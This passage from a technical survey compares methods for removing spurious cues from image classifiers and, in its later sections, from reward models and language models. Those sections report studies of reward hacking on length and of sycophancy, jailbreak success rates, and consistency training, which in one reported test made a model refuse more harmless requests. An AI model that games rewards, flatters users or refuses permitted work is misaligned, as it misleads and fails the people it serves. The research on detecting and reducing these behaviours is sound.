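In an experiment with UTKFace, a narrow set of generated images reduced worst-group accuracy. The task was to recognise a person's sex, with age as the spurious cue. Basu and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on 100 photographs from each group, but its pictures of girls covered only a narrow range of ages and ethnicities. A classifier trained on such images had a worst-group accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training on the real data. The researchers then clustered the photographs in each group and fine-tuned a separate generator for each cluster. The images became more varied, and worst-group accuracy rose to 76.0%. When the bias was much more severe, however, clustering lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.9% to 60.5%.

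### Missing groups

If the clean set contains no waterbirds on land, the cue frequency for waterbirds differs by only 0.05 between the biased and clean sets, and the squared distance between their class averages is 0.01b² instead of 0.81b². The squared distance for landbirds is still 0.81b², so about half of the total penalty remains. That may be enough to remove the cue for both classes if the backbone encodes the background in the same way for both. Otherwise, the cue can remain in the waterbird features.

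A group missing from the training data is a more serious problem. In Park and colleagues' theory, groups never seen in ordinary training typically have the highest error. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a missing group by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the full test set, averaged over the choice of missing group.

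| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, one missing | CelebA, all groups | CelebA, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| GroupDRO | 87.3% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| Compositional risk minimisation | 86.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 81.8% |

GroupDRO lost its whole advantage on Waterbirds when one group was missing, since it cannot give more weight to a group with no examples. Compositional risk minimisation instead infers the missing group from the other three. It learns one score for the bird and one for the background, adds them to predict both together, and then adjusts the result as if all four groups were equally common. The method needs a background label for every training image.

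The method assumes that bird and background make separate contributions to the logarithm of an image's probability density. The same idea suggests a way to estimate a missing average. If the bird and the background have additive effects on the representation, then

waterbirds on land = waterbirds on water − landbirds on water + landbirds on land

In the two-number model this gives (a, b) − (−a, b) + (−a, −b) = (a, −b), which is correct. The estimate combines the sampling errors of three averages, and it fails if the background affects waterbirds and landbirds differently. It also requires examples from the other three groups. If the data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, we cannot separate the effect of the bird from that of the background.

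Generating the missing group is another option, but a generator trained on the same data may have learned the same association. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) addresses this by training a diffusion model to treat attributes as independent, so that it can generate combinations absent from its training data, such as blond women. With 99.9% of training images following the bias, Basu and colleagues generated rare groups from models of common ones, such as blond men from a model of blond women. Their best versions reached 84.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA, compared with 23.5% and 27.2% for GroupDRO. On UTKFace, many of the generated images were irrelevant, and fine-tuning the generator did worse than using it unmodified.

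Synthetic images can also help test a model on a rare group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated performance from a small real test set and from a large synthetic one, then compared both estimates with results on a much larger real set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, the average error in the Matthews coefficient was 0.183 with real images and 0.081 with synthetic ones. For larger groups, real images gave the smaller error, 0.070 compared with 0.178. The crossover point would probably differ for another generator.

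### Two criteria for several cues

A clean set may balance the background but leave another cue unchanged. Chen and colleagues give two conditions that a division of the data must meet for a method to remove every cue by comparing the parts. They assume that the cues and the features that define the class are independent given the label, and that the division depends only on the cues and the label.

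The falsity exposure criterion requires every property of the cues that helps predict the label to have a different relationship with the label in at least one part of the data. Formally, for any function h of the cues, if P(label | h, g) is the same for every part g, then h must carry no information about the label. If such an h does carry information, the best classifier that meets the invariance condition still uses it. The watermark that was equally common within each class of both sets can violate this criterion.

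The label balance criterion requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every part. This matters for methods such as IRM, which require a given prediction to correspond to the same class probabilities in every part. Suppose a feature unrelated to the background is four times as likely in waterbirds as in landbirds. In a clean set with equal numbers of each class, a bird with this feature has an 80% chance of being a waterbird. In the Waterbirds training set, where 23% of the images show waterbirds, the chance is only 54%. IRM would penalise the feature for this difference, which comes only from the class proportions.

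A matching penalty that works within each class does not need equal class proportions, but it does need the cues to be exposed.

Chen and colleagues tested both criteria on the same coloured and patched digits that they used to compare validation data. The colour agreed with the label in 90% of the training images, and the position of the patch agreed in 70%. Since colour is the stronger cue, inferring two groups from an ordinary model's predictions in effect splits the images by whether the colour agrees with the label. The patch's position still agrees with the label 70% of the time in both groups, so it still helps predict the label and the split doesn't reveal it as spurious.

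Their own method instead uses a reference model that predicts from the cues. The method sorts the images by its predictions and keeps splitting them until the predictions are nearly unrelated to the label within each part. It then weights the images to equalise the class proportions. The table shows results with an IRM penalty for parts defined by the true cues. The best possible accuracy without the cues was again 75%.

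| Division | Both cues exposed | Labels balanced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees or disagrees with the label | no | yes | 63.9% |
| Parts with similar cue-based predictions | yes | yes | 70.2% |
| The same parts with distorted label weights | yes | no | 59.4% |

The results agree with the theory, but the label weights also make the cues less informative in the classification loss itself, which could help even without a penalty. When a reference model inferred the groups, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 54.5% for a within-class MMD penalty, which in theory does not need balanced labels. Accuracy barely changed for predictive group invariance.

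On a language task where word overlap was the cue, the new division raised accuracy with the MMD penalty from 64.3% to 70.8%. Balancing the labels without changing the division did not help. These tests used tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples and no separate clean set. Someone assembling a clean set can apply this by listing the likely cues and making sure that each one's frequency within each class differs from its frequency in the biased set.

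### Checks before training

The simplest check is to count the clean examples by class, cue and, where possible, subtype. For each class, the squared difference in cue frequency between the biased and clean sets shows how strong Version A's penalty will be. On Waterbirds, a balanced clean set typically gives a value of 0.20, while 0.02 means the clean set has kept much of the bias.

A second check is to train a classifier, separately within each class, to tell the biased set from the clean set. It can use representations from an existing network, and its score should come from held-out examples. Because the cue's frequency differs between the sets, the classifier should be able to partly separate even an ideal clean set from the biased one. If 95% of biased waterbirds and 50% of clean ones have water behind them, a classifier that uses only the background has an AUROC of 0.725. If 80% of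 the clean ones do, the AUROC is 0.575. A score near 0.5 suggests that the sets differ too little or that the classifier is too weak, while a score near 1 suggests that the sets differ in something besides the cue.

Repeating the test on waterbirds with water backgrounds removes the background's contribution, so the score should be close to 0.5. With 20 clean examples, the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.065, so small departures from 0.5 could be noise.

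A high score in this repeated test shows that the sets differ but not how, since the classifier may use whichever difference is easiest to detect. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes this problem in programs that detect synthetic images, which can rely on file compression, resolution or subject matter instead of traces of the generator. Saving all the images in the same format and at the same resolution, then rerunning the test, can show whether format or resolution explains the score.

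The score also does not measure how much a difference between the sets harms the bird classifier. The sets could be perfectly distinguishable because of a slight difference in colour balance that the bird classifier might lose nothing by ignoring. A difference in species could give a much lower score and still cause the penalty to suppress features the bird classifier needs. To tell these cases apart, one can train the bird classifier with and without the penalty and compare its accuracy on held-out examples of each species and background.

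## Alternatives to the penalty, with and without a clean set

Someone who has collected a clean set could skip the penalty and retrain the head on those images. This takes seconds if the representations are already computed, leaves the backbone unchanged, and needs no penalty weight. Researchers have also tested retraining with small balanced sets, but they have not done so for Version A of the penalty.

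The two-number model strengthens this objection. In the earlier example with a = b = 1, a head fitted to the biased data misclassifies 50% of waterbirds on land. In a large balanced set the background does not predict the bird, so a head fitted to that set gives the background no weight and misclassifies 15.9% of every group. A penalty that removed the background completely would reach the same 15.9%, but only after training the whole network.

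### Retraining the head on balanced data

The standard version of this idea is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased set with ordinary training.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the head.
3. Take labelled examples that the network has not seen, and drop some at random until every group is the same size.
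4. Fit a new linear head to the representations of the remaining examples.

Step 3 normally requires cue labels on the held-out examples. If someone has already balanced the clean set, class labels are enough.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, collected worst-group accuracies for DFR and two methods that retrain the whole network:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
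|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

On three of the four data sets, DFR either beat GroupDRO or came within two points of it, although GroupDRO uses cue labels on the whole training set. The figures come from different papers, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

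Hill and colleagues found that a head retrained at a given group balance scored about as well as a whole network trained at that balance, with a correlation above 0.9 between the two scores on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Equal groups are not always best, however, because worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

These benchmarks offer more balanced data than many users will have. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, limited DFR to between 25 and 200 labelled images per group. They used Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which a coloured bandage appears with half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, with their own method in the "muting" rows.

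| Method and data | No correction | 25 per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DFR, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 30.3% | 58.4% | 73.0% |
| Muting, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Muting, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

On ISIC, DFR scored 13 points lower than no correction with 25 images per group and 3 points lower with 50. The test set has only 100 images per group, so the 3-point drop could be chance, but the 13-point drop is less likely to be. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so many different heads fit the 100 training images perfectly, and some of them rely on patterns that occur in those images by chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because an AlexNet has even more features and gained 8 points on ISIC from the same 25 images per group.

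Muting changes the representation but not the head. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a longer vector whose entries are mostly zero, and can convert that vector back. Ahsan and colleagues measure how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the cue, set the most correlated 1% to zero, and convert the vector back into a representation for the original head to use.

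For a cue with two values, this correlation is proportional to the difference between the entry's averages with and without the cue, divided by the entry's standard deviation. Muting therefore targets the same differences as Version B but removes them without retraining the backbone. It reached 74.3% on ISIC with 25 images per group, even when all the labelled images showed benign lesions. But DFR did better for an AlexNet on Waterbirds with 25 images per group, reaching 58.4% compared with 41.2% for muting.

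### When a new head is not enough

A balanced head does not use the cue, but the backbone still encodes it. In the two-number example, later fitting a head to biased data brings back the 50% error, and the frozen-backbone tests showed the same problem on CelebA.

This matters if other people will train their own heads on the backbone. It also matters if an application uses the representations directly, for example to search for similar photographs, because then no balanced head reduces the influence of the background. For a finished classifier that nobody will retrain, the leftover cue does little harm, and the small amount of compute DFR needs is a strong reason to try it first.

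Retraining the head can also fail on the original task if the backbone mixes the cue with the class. Suppose the representation is a single number, y + 2c, where y is the class and c is the cue, each ±1. Waterbirds score 3 on water and −1 on land, while landbirds score 1 on water and −3 on land. No threshold separates the two kinds of bird, however balanced the data, so only a change to the backbone can help.

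*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) analyses a linear model in which each feature responds about equally to the class and the cue. In this model, retraining the head does not change the overall weight on the cue. DFR's benchmark results suggest that many real backbones separate the class and the cue more than this model assumes.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

The simplest way to correct the whole network is to weight each training example inversely to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would then count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

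GroupDRO adjusts the weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies every group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. With η = 0.01, the weight of a group with a steady loss of 2 grows by a factor of about 6.7 over 100 batches, relative to the weight of a group with a steady loss of 0.1. Both methods need a cue label on every training example, which a small clean set cannot provide directly.

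JTT guesses which examples belong to the rare groups instead of using those labels. It gives extra weight to the examples that its first network gets wrong, because these should often come from the rare groups. That network's training has to be short, because a network that has memorised the training set makes no mistakes on it.

Papers disagree about whether JTT needs cue labels. Li and colleagues list it as needing none, while *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* lists it as needing them for validation. The second description is more useful in practice, since users must choose the length of the first stage and the extra weight. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang likewise note that methods which infer groups still need labelled validation groups to specify which bias to correct. A small clean set can serve this purpose.

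Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) applies a similar idea to the head alone. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the ordinary model's probability for the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Hill and colleagues attribute the gains of both AFR and DFR to better balance between the groups.

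### Mixing clean examples into the biased set

DFR discards the biased set when it fits the new head, which leaves few examples to learn from. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, combine the two sets. For each biased example x, their method picks a random clean example x′ of the same class and replaces x with

(1 − s)·x + s·x′

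where s is between 0 and 1. The label stays the same. A second setting controls what share of the biased examples to mix. If x and x′ are representations, the method retrains only the head, and if they are images, it can fine-tune the whole network. The clean examples need cue labels unless someone has already balanced them, while the biased ones need only class labels.

In the two-number model, mixing every biased example with a clean one, where s is the weight on the clean one, shrinks the background's average among waterbirds from 0.9b to 0.9b(1 − s) and leaves the bird's average at a. Setting s to 0 gives the biased data, and setting it to 1 gives copies of the clean examples.

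An intermediate value of s usually works best. Xue and colleagues simulated 120,000 biased and 128 clean examples, so each clean example appeared in about 940 mixtures. As s increased, the worst-group loss first fell because the cue became less informative, then rose because the model fitted the noise in the 128 clean examples. The best s was larger when the bias was stronger.

Mixing can also help when a cue occurs in only one class. If flames appear only in photographs of lighters, the existing photographs can't form a balanced set. The method blends photographs of lit lighters into every other class, so a flame no longer indicates a single label. This also adds traces of lighters to the other classes, so s needs careful tuning. In an experiment on toxic comments, the training data contained no harmless comments about one demographic group. Data mixing reached a worst-group accuracy of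 62.8%, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative tested.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh train the teacher on a small clean subset and the student on the large biased set. The cue is absent from their clean subset, whereas a clean set in the usual sense balances it.

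The teacher and student networks each have a small linear classifier attached to several layers. The student's loss is the sum of the usual classification loss on the biased images and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions at those layers. Training with this loss changes the whole student network. The method needs class labels on both sets but no cue labels, although someone has to recognise the cue well enough to keep it out of the teacher's images.

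One experiment used 2,914 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect a collapsed lung. The researchers added a small square to every diseased image in the student's training data and to none of the healthy ones. The teacher learned from a separate 20% of the images, which had no squares. In the test set, the square was equally common in both classes. The detection gap is the difference between the model's detection rates for diseased images with and without the square.

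| Training | AUROC | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on biased images | 0.533 | 100 points |
| Distillation at the final output only | 0.640 | 66 points |
| Distillation at five inner layers and the output | 0.747 | 8 points |
| Ordinary, on images without the square | 0.755 | 2 points |

Matching only the final output fails because the student can often reproduce the teacher's answer by detecting the square. The inner layers give more guidance because networks trained with an easy cue became confident in earlier layers than networks trained without one, and matching the teacher's inner layers discourages this.

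The teacher does not need much data. With skin lesions, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the detection gap substantially. About 400 X-rays from another institution helped less than about 140 from the student's own source. Stray cues in the teacher's data were a more serious problem. When 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained the cue, the student's results already worsened if the cue was a square in a fixed position or faint noise across the image. If the cue was a square whose position varied, the results held up at 15%.

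The student also did much better than GroupDRO and JTT when the cue matched the label in 95% of cases. But the researchers did not tune those methods for these data or give them the clean images. They also left out the teacher on its own and a head retrained on the teacher's images, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation beats DFR.

### Estimating the clean average without a clean set

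Version A uses the clean set only to find out what each class average would be if the cue were uninformative. *Let Samples Speak* estimates this average from class labels alone:

1. Train an ordinary network, freeze its backbone and compute the average representation of each class.
2. Within each class, separate the examples that are closer to another class's average from the rest.
3. Average each part and take the midpoint of the two averages as the unbiased class average.
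4. Learn a scale and a centre for each feature, shared by all classes, that bring every example as close as possible to the midpoint of its class.
5. Train a new head on the transformed features. Draw half of each batch from the misplaced examples that the transformation returned to their own class, and half from the examples that were closest to their own class from the start.

The two-number model shows why the midpoint can work. With 95% bias, waterbirds average (a, 0.9b) and landbirds average (−a, −0.9b). A waterbird on land is at (a, −b), apart from noise. Its squared distance is 3.61b² from the waterbird average and 4a² + 0.01b² from the landbird average, so it is closer to the landbird average when b is greater than about 1.05a. Waterbirds on water remain closest to their own average. Splitting waterbirds by their nearest class average therefore separates the two backgrounds, and the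 midpoint of (a, b) and (a, −b) is (a, 0), the waterbird average in a balanced clean set. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result under the same condition.

The method fails when the cue is weaker than this. If b = a, no bird crosses over in the noise-free model, so the method has nothing to average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit their method.

Examples can also fall on the other class's side for reasons unrelated to a cue. Suppose b = 0 and the bird's number averages 1 for waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of waterbirds then fall on the landbirds' side because they look unusual. They average −0.53 and the rest average 1.29, so the midpoint between the two averages is 0.38 instead of 1. Fitting the transformation towards this midpoint would weaken the feature that identifies the bird.

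*Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tries to make the split more reliable. It uses networks trained on other data or for other purposes, and splits every class once with each network's features, using the same distance rule. The method takes only the list of examples in each part from each network, so the networks' features need not be comparable.

It then tests each split in the representation of the model it is correcting. It computes the midpoints, fits a transformation and checks which misplaced examples return to their own class. It gives those examples extra weight when training the new head, and more if this happens for several splits. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

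| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

Both methods fit their corrections on validation images. On Waterbirds, those images are already balanced across backgrounds within each class, so the result does not show how the methods would perform without balanced data. CelebA is a better test because its validation images are skewed like its training images. There, replacing all the other networks' splits with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the splits contain useful information. But adding one random split to the model's own raised accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a one-point gain from adding another network's split is weak evidence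 that the split is informative.

The follow-up can still use only examples that the original model misplaces, so it does not solve the problem of weak cues. It also needs a frozen representation that keeps enough information about the class, and suitable extra networks may be scarce in specialised fields. Both methods leave the backbone unchanged.

A simpler option is to whiten the representation before fitting the head, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two features are correlated. Ordinary heads usually have a penalty on large weights, which favours features with a large spread. If the background's number varies five times as much as the bird's, a weight one-fifth as large has the same effect on the score and adds 1/25 as much to the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage without any cue labels.

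Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found that whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature separately, without removing correlations, did about 10 points worse than no scaling. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no clear difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious cue may not have an unusually large spread. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds.

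### Choosing a method

The suggestions below are starting points. Every row also requires some held-out examples with cue labels to measure worst-group accuracy.

| Situation | Try first | Labels for training | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished classifier, about 100 or more clean images per group | DFR | Class labels on a balanced clean set | Head |
| Only 25 to 50 clean images per group | Muting or data mixing, compared with DFR and no correction | Cue labels on the clean images | Features before the head (muting), or the head (mixing) |
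| Cue labels on the whole training set | GroupDRO, with Version B of the penalty if others will reuse the backbone | Class and cue labels on all examples | Whole network |
| Clean set large enough only for choosing settings | JTT | Class labels on the biased set | Whole network |
| Small clean set, and others will reuse the backbone | Distillation, or Version A as an experiment | Class labels on both sets | Whole network |
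| Cue present in every example of one class and absent from the others | Distillation from a teacher that never saw the cue | Class labels on both sets | Whole network |
| Cue found in only one class | Data mixing across classes | Cue labels on a few examples | Head or whole network |
| No clean set for training | Whitening, then *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* | Class labels | Rescaled features and head |

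## Use in reward models and language models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. If people tend to choose longer or more agreeable answers, the reward model can learn to reward length or agreement itself, and a language model trained to earn high scores will then give longer or more agreeable answers even when they are no better.

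For each comparison, the usual training loss is

−log σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the chosen answer's lead grows.

### Matching across bins of the cue

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add an MMD penalty to this loss. Length has many values, so they sort answers into bins by length and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. Thirty bins make 435 pairs, and a batch of 128 comparisons puts only eight or nine answers in each bin on average, so the estimated distances are noisy.

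The paper's text describes matching the representations, but its loss formula matches the rewards, which can leave the cue in the backbone.

The penalty has two versions. The unconditional version compares bins using all their answers, so it is a form of overall matching. The conditional version separates chosen answers from rejected ones and compares bins within each set, as Version B does within each class. Both versions need the cue's value for every answer, and neither uses a clean set. The paper's causal argument from counterfactual invariance supports only the unconditional version.

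### Tests on four kinds of bias

The sycophancy experiment used 1,727 constructed examples in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They trained Llama-3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

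This measure can exaggerate the improvement, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, that chance would be 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% for the three results. The user was right in these prompts, so the test measures reliance on a phrase, not agreement with false claims.

The conditional version's better results are consistent with the causal theory. The researchers added the phrase after determining which answer was the chosen one, so the label causes the cue and matching within each class is appropriate. An overall penalty also discourages correct answers here, because most answers with the phrase are correct.

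**Concepts in reviews.** The prompt asked for the sentiment of a review, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The researchers filtered the training reviews so that every positive one involved a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts per data set. Bias measures how far the concept moves the trained language model towards either label, and accuracy is measured on reviews that involve the concept.

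| Reviews | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

On IMDB, the conditional version reduced bias the most, but its accuracy was not far above chance, and a model with accuracy that low can show little bias.

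The gains from the unconditional version are hard to explain if it matched rewards. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to "positive" and −1 to "negative" whenever a review mentions food. Each review comes with both answers, so half the rewards in the food bin are +1 and half are −1, as they would be if the model judged every review correctly. An unconditional penalty on rewards could not detect this shortcut, though a penalty on representations might.

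**Discrimination.** Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 examples that mention demographic terms and sorted them into 60 bins by combining four age, three gender and five racial categories. The trained models made decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of age, race and gender, measured by regression coefficients, was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when a person's gender could be inferred only from their name, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty.

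**Length.** The researchers trained 60 language models with the MMD penalty under different settings, and 56 without it. Most of the 56 used an explicit length penalty instead. In smoothed curves, both MMD versions had higher win rates against the starting model than the models trained without MMD. Raising λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

### What replaces the class and the clean set

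Unlike "waterbird", which describes a single image, "chosen" describes the result of a comparison, so the same answer can be chosen over a worse one and rejected for a better one. The spurious cue can also cause the "chosen" label to be wrong, whereas the background of an image doesn't change whether the bird is a waterbird.

Suppose people always compare a long answer with a short one, and each is equally likely to be good or poor. They choose the better answer, or the long one if the two are equally good. The long answer then wins three times out of four. Among the chosen answers, 67% of the long ones and all of the short ones are good. The scores of a reward model that measured only quality would therefore be independent of length overall but not among chosen answers, so the conditional penalty would distort them. This agrees with Veitch and colleagues' advice to match overall when people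 assign the label in response to the input and there is no selection.

A good clean set needs judges who disregard length, so it cannot be selected from the same data. Keeping equal numbers of wins for long and short answers makes length useless for predicting the winner, but the short winners are still better than the long ones.

With such judges, a counterpart of Version A could treat each comparison as one example, subtract the rejected answer's representation from the chosen answer's, and average the results. Suppose the representation stores quality as ±a and length as ±b. In the example above, the average difference is then (a, b) with the biased judges and (a, 0) with judges who break ties at random. Anything the prompt adds equally to both representations cancels out. Wang and colleagues did not test this design.

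Unlike the photographs given to an image classifier, the answers given to a reward model also change in response to it, because a language model trained against it learns to produce whatever scores highly. A small remaining preference for longer answers can then have a large effect, and the guarantee about changes in a cue's frequency does not cover answers unlike those in the training data.

### Separating causal from non-causal factors

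Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do without cue labels in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into 128 "causal" numbers, which the reward head uses, and 512 others. An adversary learns to predict preferences from the 512 while the backbone learns to prevent this. A further loss term trains the two parts to preserve the original representation between them.

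In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the average reward across length groups was 0.03 with CausalRM and 0.09 with the MMD penalty. In a dialogue test with a misleading stock phrase, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model.

However, nothing in the loss identifies length as spurious. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the preference loss favours storing it among the causal numbers, and the adversary pushes it out of the others. The method therefore relies on the causal and spurious factors being separable, an assumption Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

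### Matching the same input with and without the cue

When a cue is easy to add or remove, training can compare two versions of the same input. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) penalises a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, changes that should not affect the ranking cut accuracy by 16.6 points for an ordinary model and 8.7 points for one trained this way. The training also lowered accuracy on the unaltered comparisons from 70.6% to 66.4%, so accuracy on the altered ones rose by only 3.6 points. *DynaCF* (2026) uses similar rewrites to measure reliance on a cue. It neutralises features such as formatting or verbosity in the chosen answer and records how much that answer's lead changes.

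Consistency training applies the idea to the language model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two forms of it. Output matching, which Chua and colleagues introduced, records the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a cue, such as "I like answer A". Activation matching, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, minimises

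average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the vector of activations at one layer and token, and h₀ is the corresponding vector from the frozen starting model. The average covers all layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The target is constant, like the fixed clean average in Version A, but every example has its own.

The table shows how often each model avoided choosing a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

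| Model | Before | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by less than three points. The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation matching reduced it only to 52.2%. Output matching also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, compared with 95.2% for activation matching.

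Output matching reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B even though the distance between the model's paired activations grew during training. Paired activations therefore don't need to be close together for a model to resist a cue.

### Pairs compared with class averages

Matching pairs of examples requires changing the cue and nothing else. This is easy for a sentence in a prompt but hard for length, since cutting an answer in half usually changes its content. Wang and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for comparing distributions instead. Matching class averages requires only examples from each group and their class labels, though matching pairs doesn't require the labels.

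Pairs also avoid much of the sampling noise. Both versions of an input share the same content, so if the noise is also the same in both, they differ by exactly 2b in the cue's number in the two-number model. Averages over different examples have the extra S/n terms.

If changing the cue moves an input's representation by at most ε, and the head's weight vector has length L, the score changes by at most L·ε. When ε is zero, the prediction cannot change. If only the class averages are equal, every individual prediction can still change, as the results of Fawkes and Evans imply.

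This stronger guarantee covers only the inputs and cues used in training. The training also preserves whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including mistakes. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused in their clean form. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

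### When the cue is sometimes right

In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* whether consistency training also makes models ignore correct suggestions. They applied four methods to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The methods matched outputs, activations, attention patterns or how often the model gave the suggested answer. Training used 1,213 multiple-choice questions that began with a suggested answer, and the suggestion was correct in 239 of them.

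The main test used questions that the models answered wrongly when given no suggestion. The table shows how often the models followed a correct or a wrong suggestion placed before the answer options, both before and after training.

| What training matched | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
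| Activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention patterns | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Answer rates | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if helpful cue following falls by at most half as much as harmful cue following. Over all positions, helpful cue following fell by 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful cue following in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, matching outputs on Llama, the ratio was 3.6 because harmful cue following barely fell.

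Two features of the experiment make this result less surprising. Before training, the models followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell the two apart. The training suggestions were also right 20% of the time, near the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so ignoring them was close to the best policy.

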